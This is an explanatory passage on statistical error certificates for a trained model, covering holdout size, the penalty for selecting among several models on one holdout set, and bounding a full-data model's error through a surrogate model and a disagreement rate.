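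Holding out 200 examples is a reasonable choice. If the error scales as $n^{-0.3}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, training on 800 instead of 1,000 raises the error from 10% to 10.7%, and the certificate rises by less than a point. Holding out 300 instead of 200 would lower the certificate by only 0.9 points, before counting the loss of training data. The company should choose the 200 at random before doing anything else, and use them only once. If it tests 20 models on them and keeps the best, a measured error of 10% gives a certificate of 17.3% instead of 14.2%.

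The company may still want to deploy a model trained on all 1,000 examples. If it has 5,000 unlabelled inputs, it can bound that model's error with the method of Bazinet and colleagues, using the model trained on 800 examples as the surrogate. Suppose the two models disagree on 100 of those inputs, and the company splits the failure probability equally between the bound on the surrogate's error and the bound on the disagreement rate. The final model's error bound is then $15.0\%+2.4\%=17.4\%$.

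If all 1,000 labels have already been used for training, labelling 100 new examples would give a certificate of 16.4% at the same error rate. A description-length bound is worth computing if new labels are unavailable and the model differs only very slightly from one built without the data.
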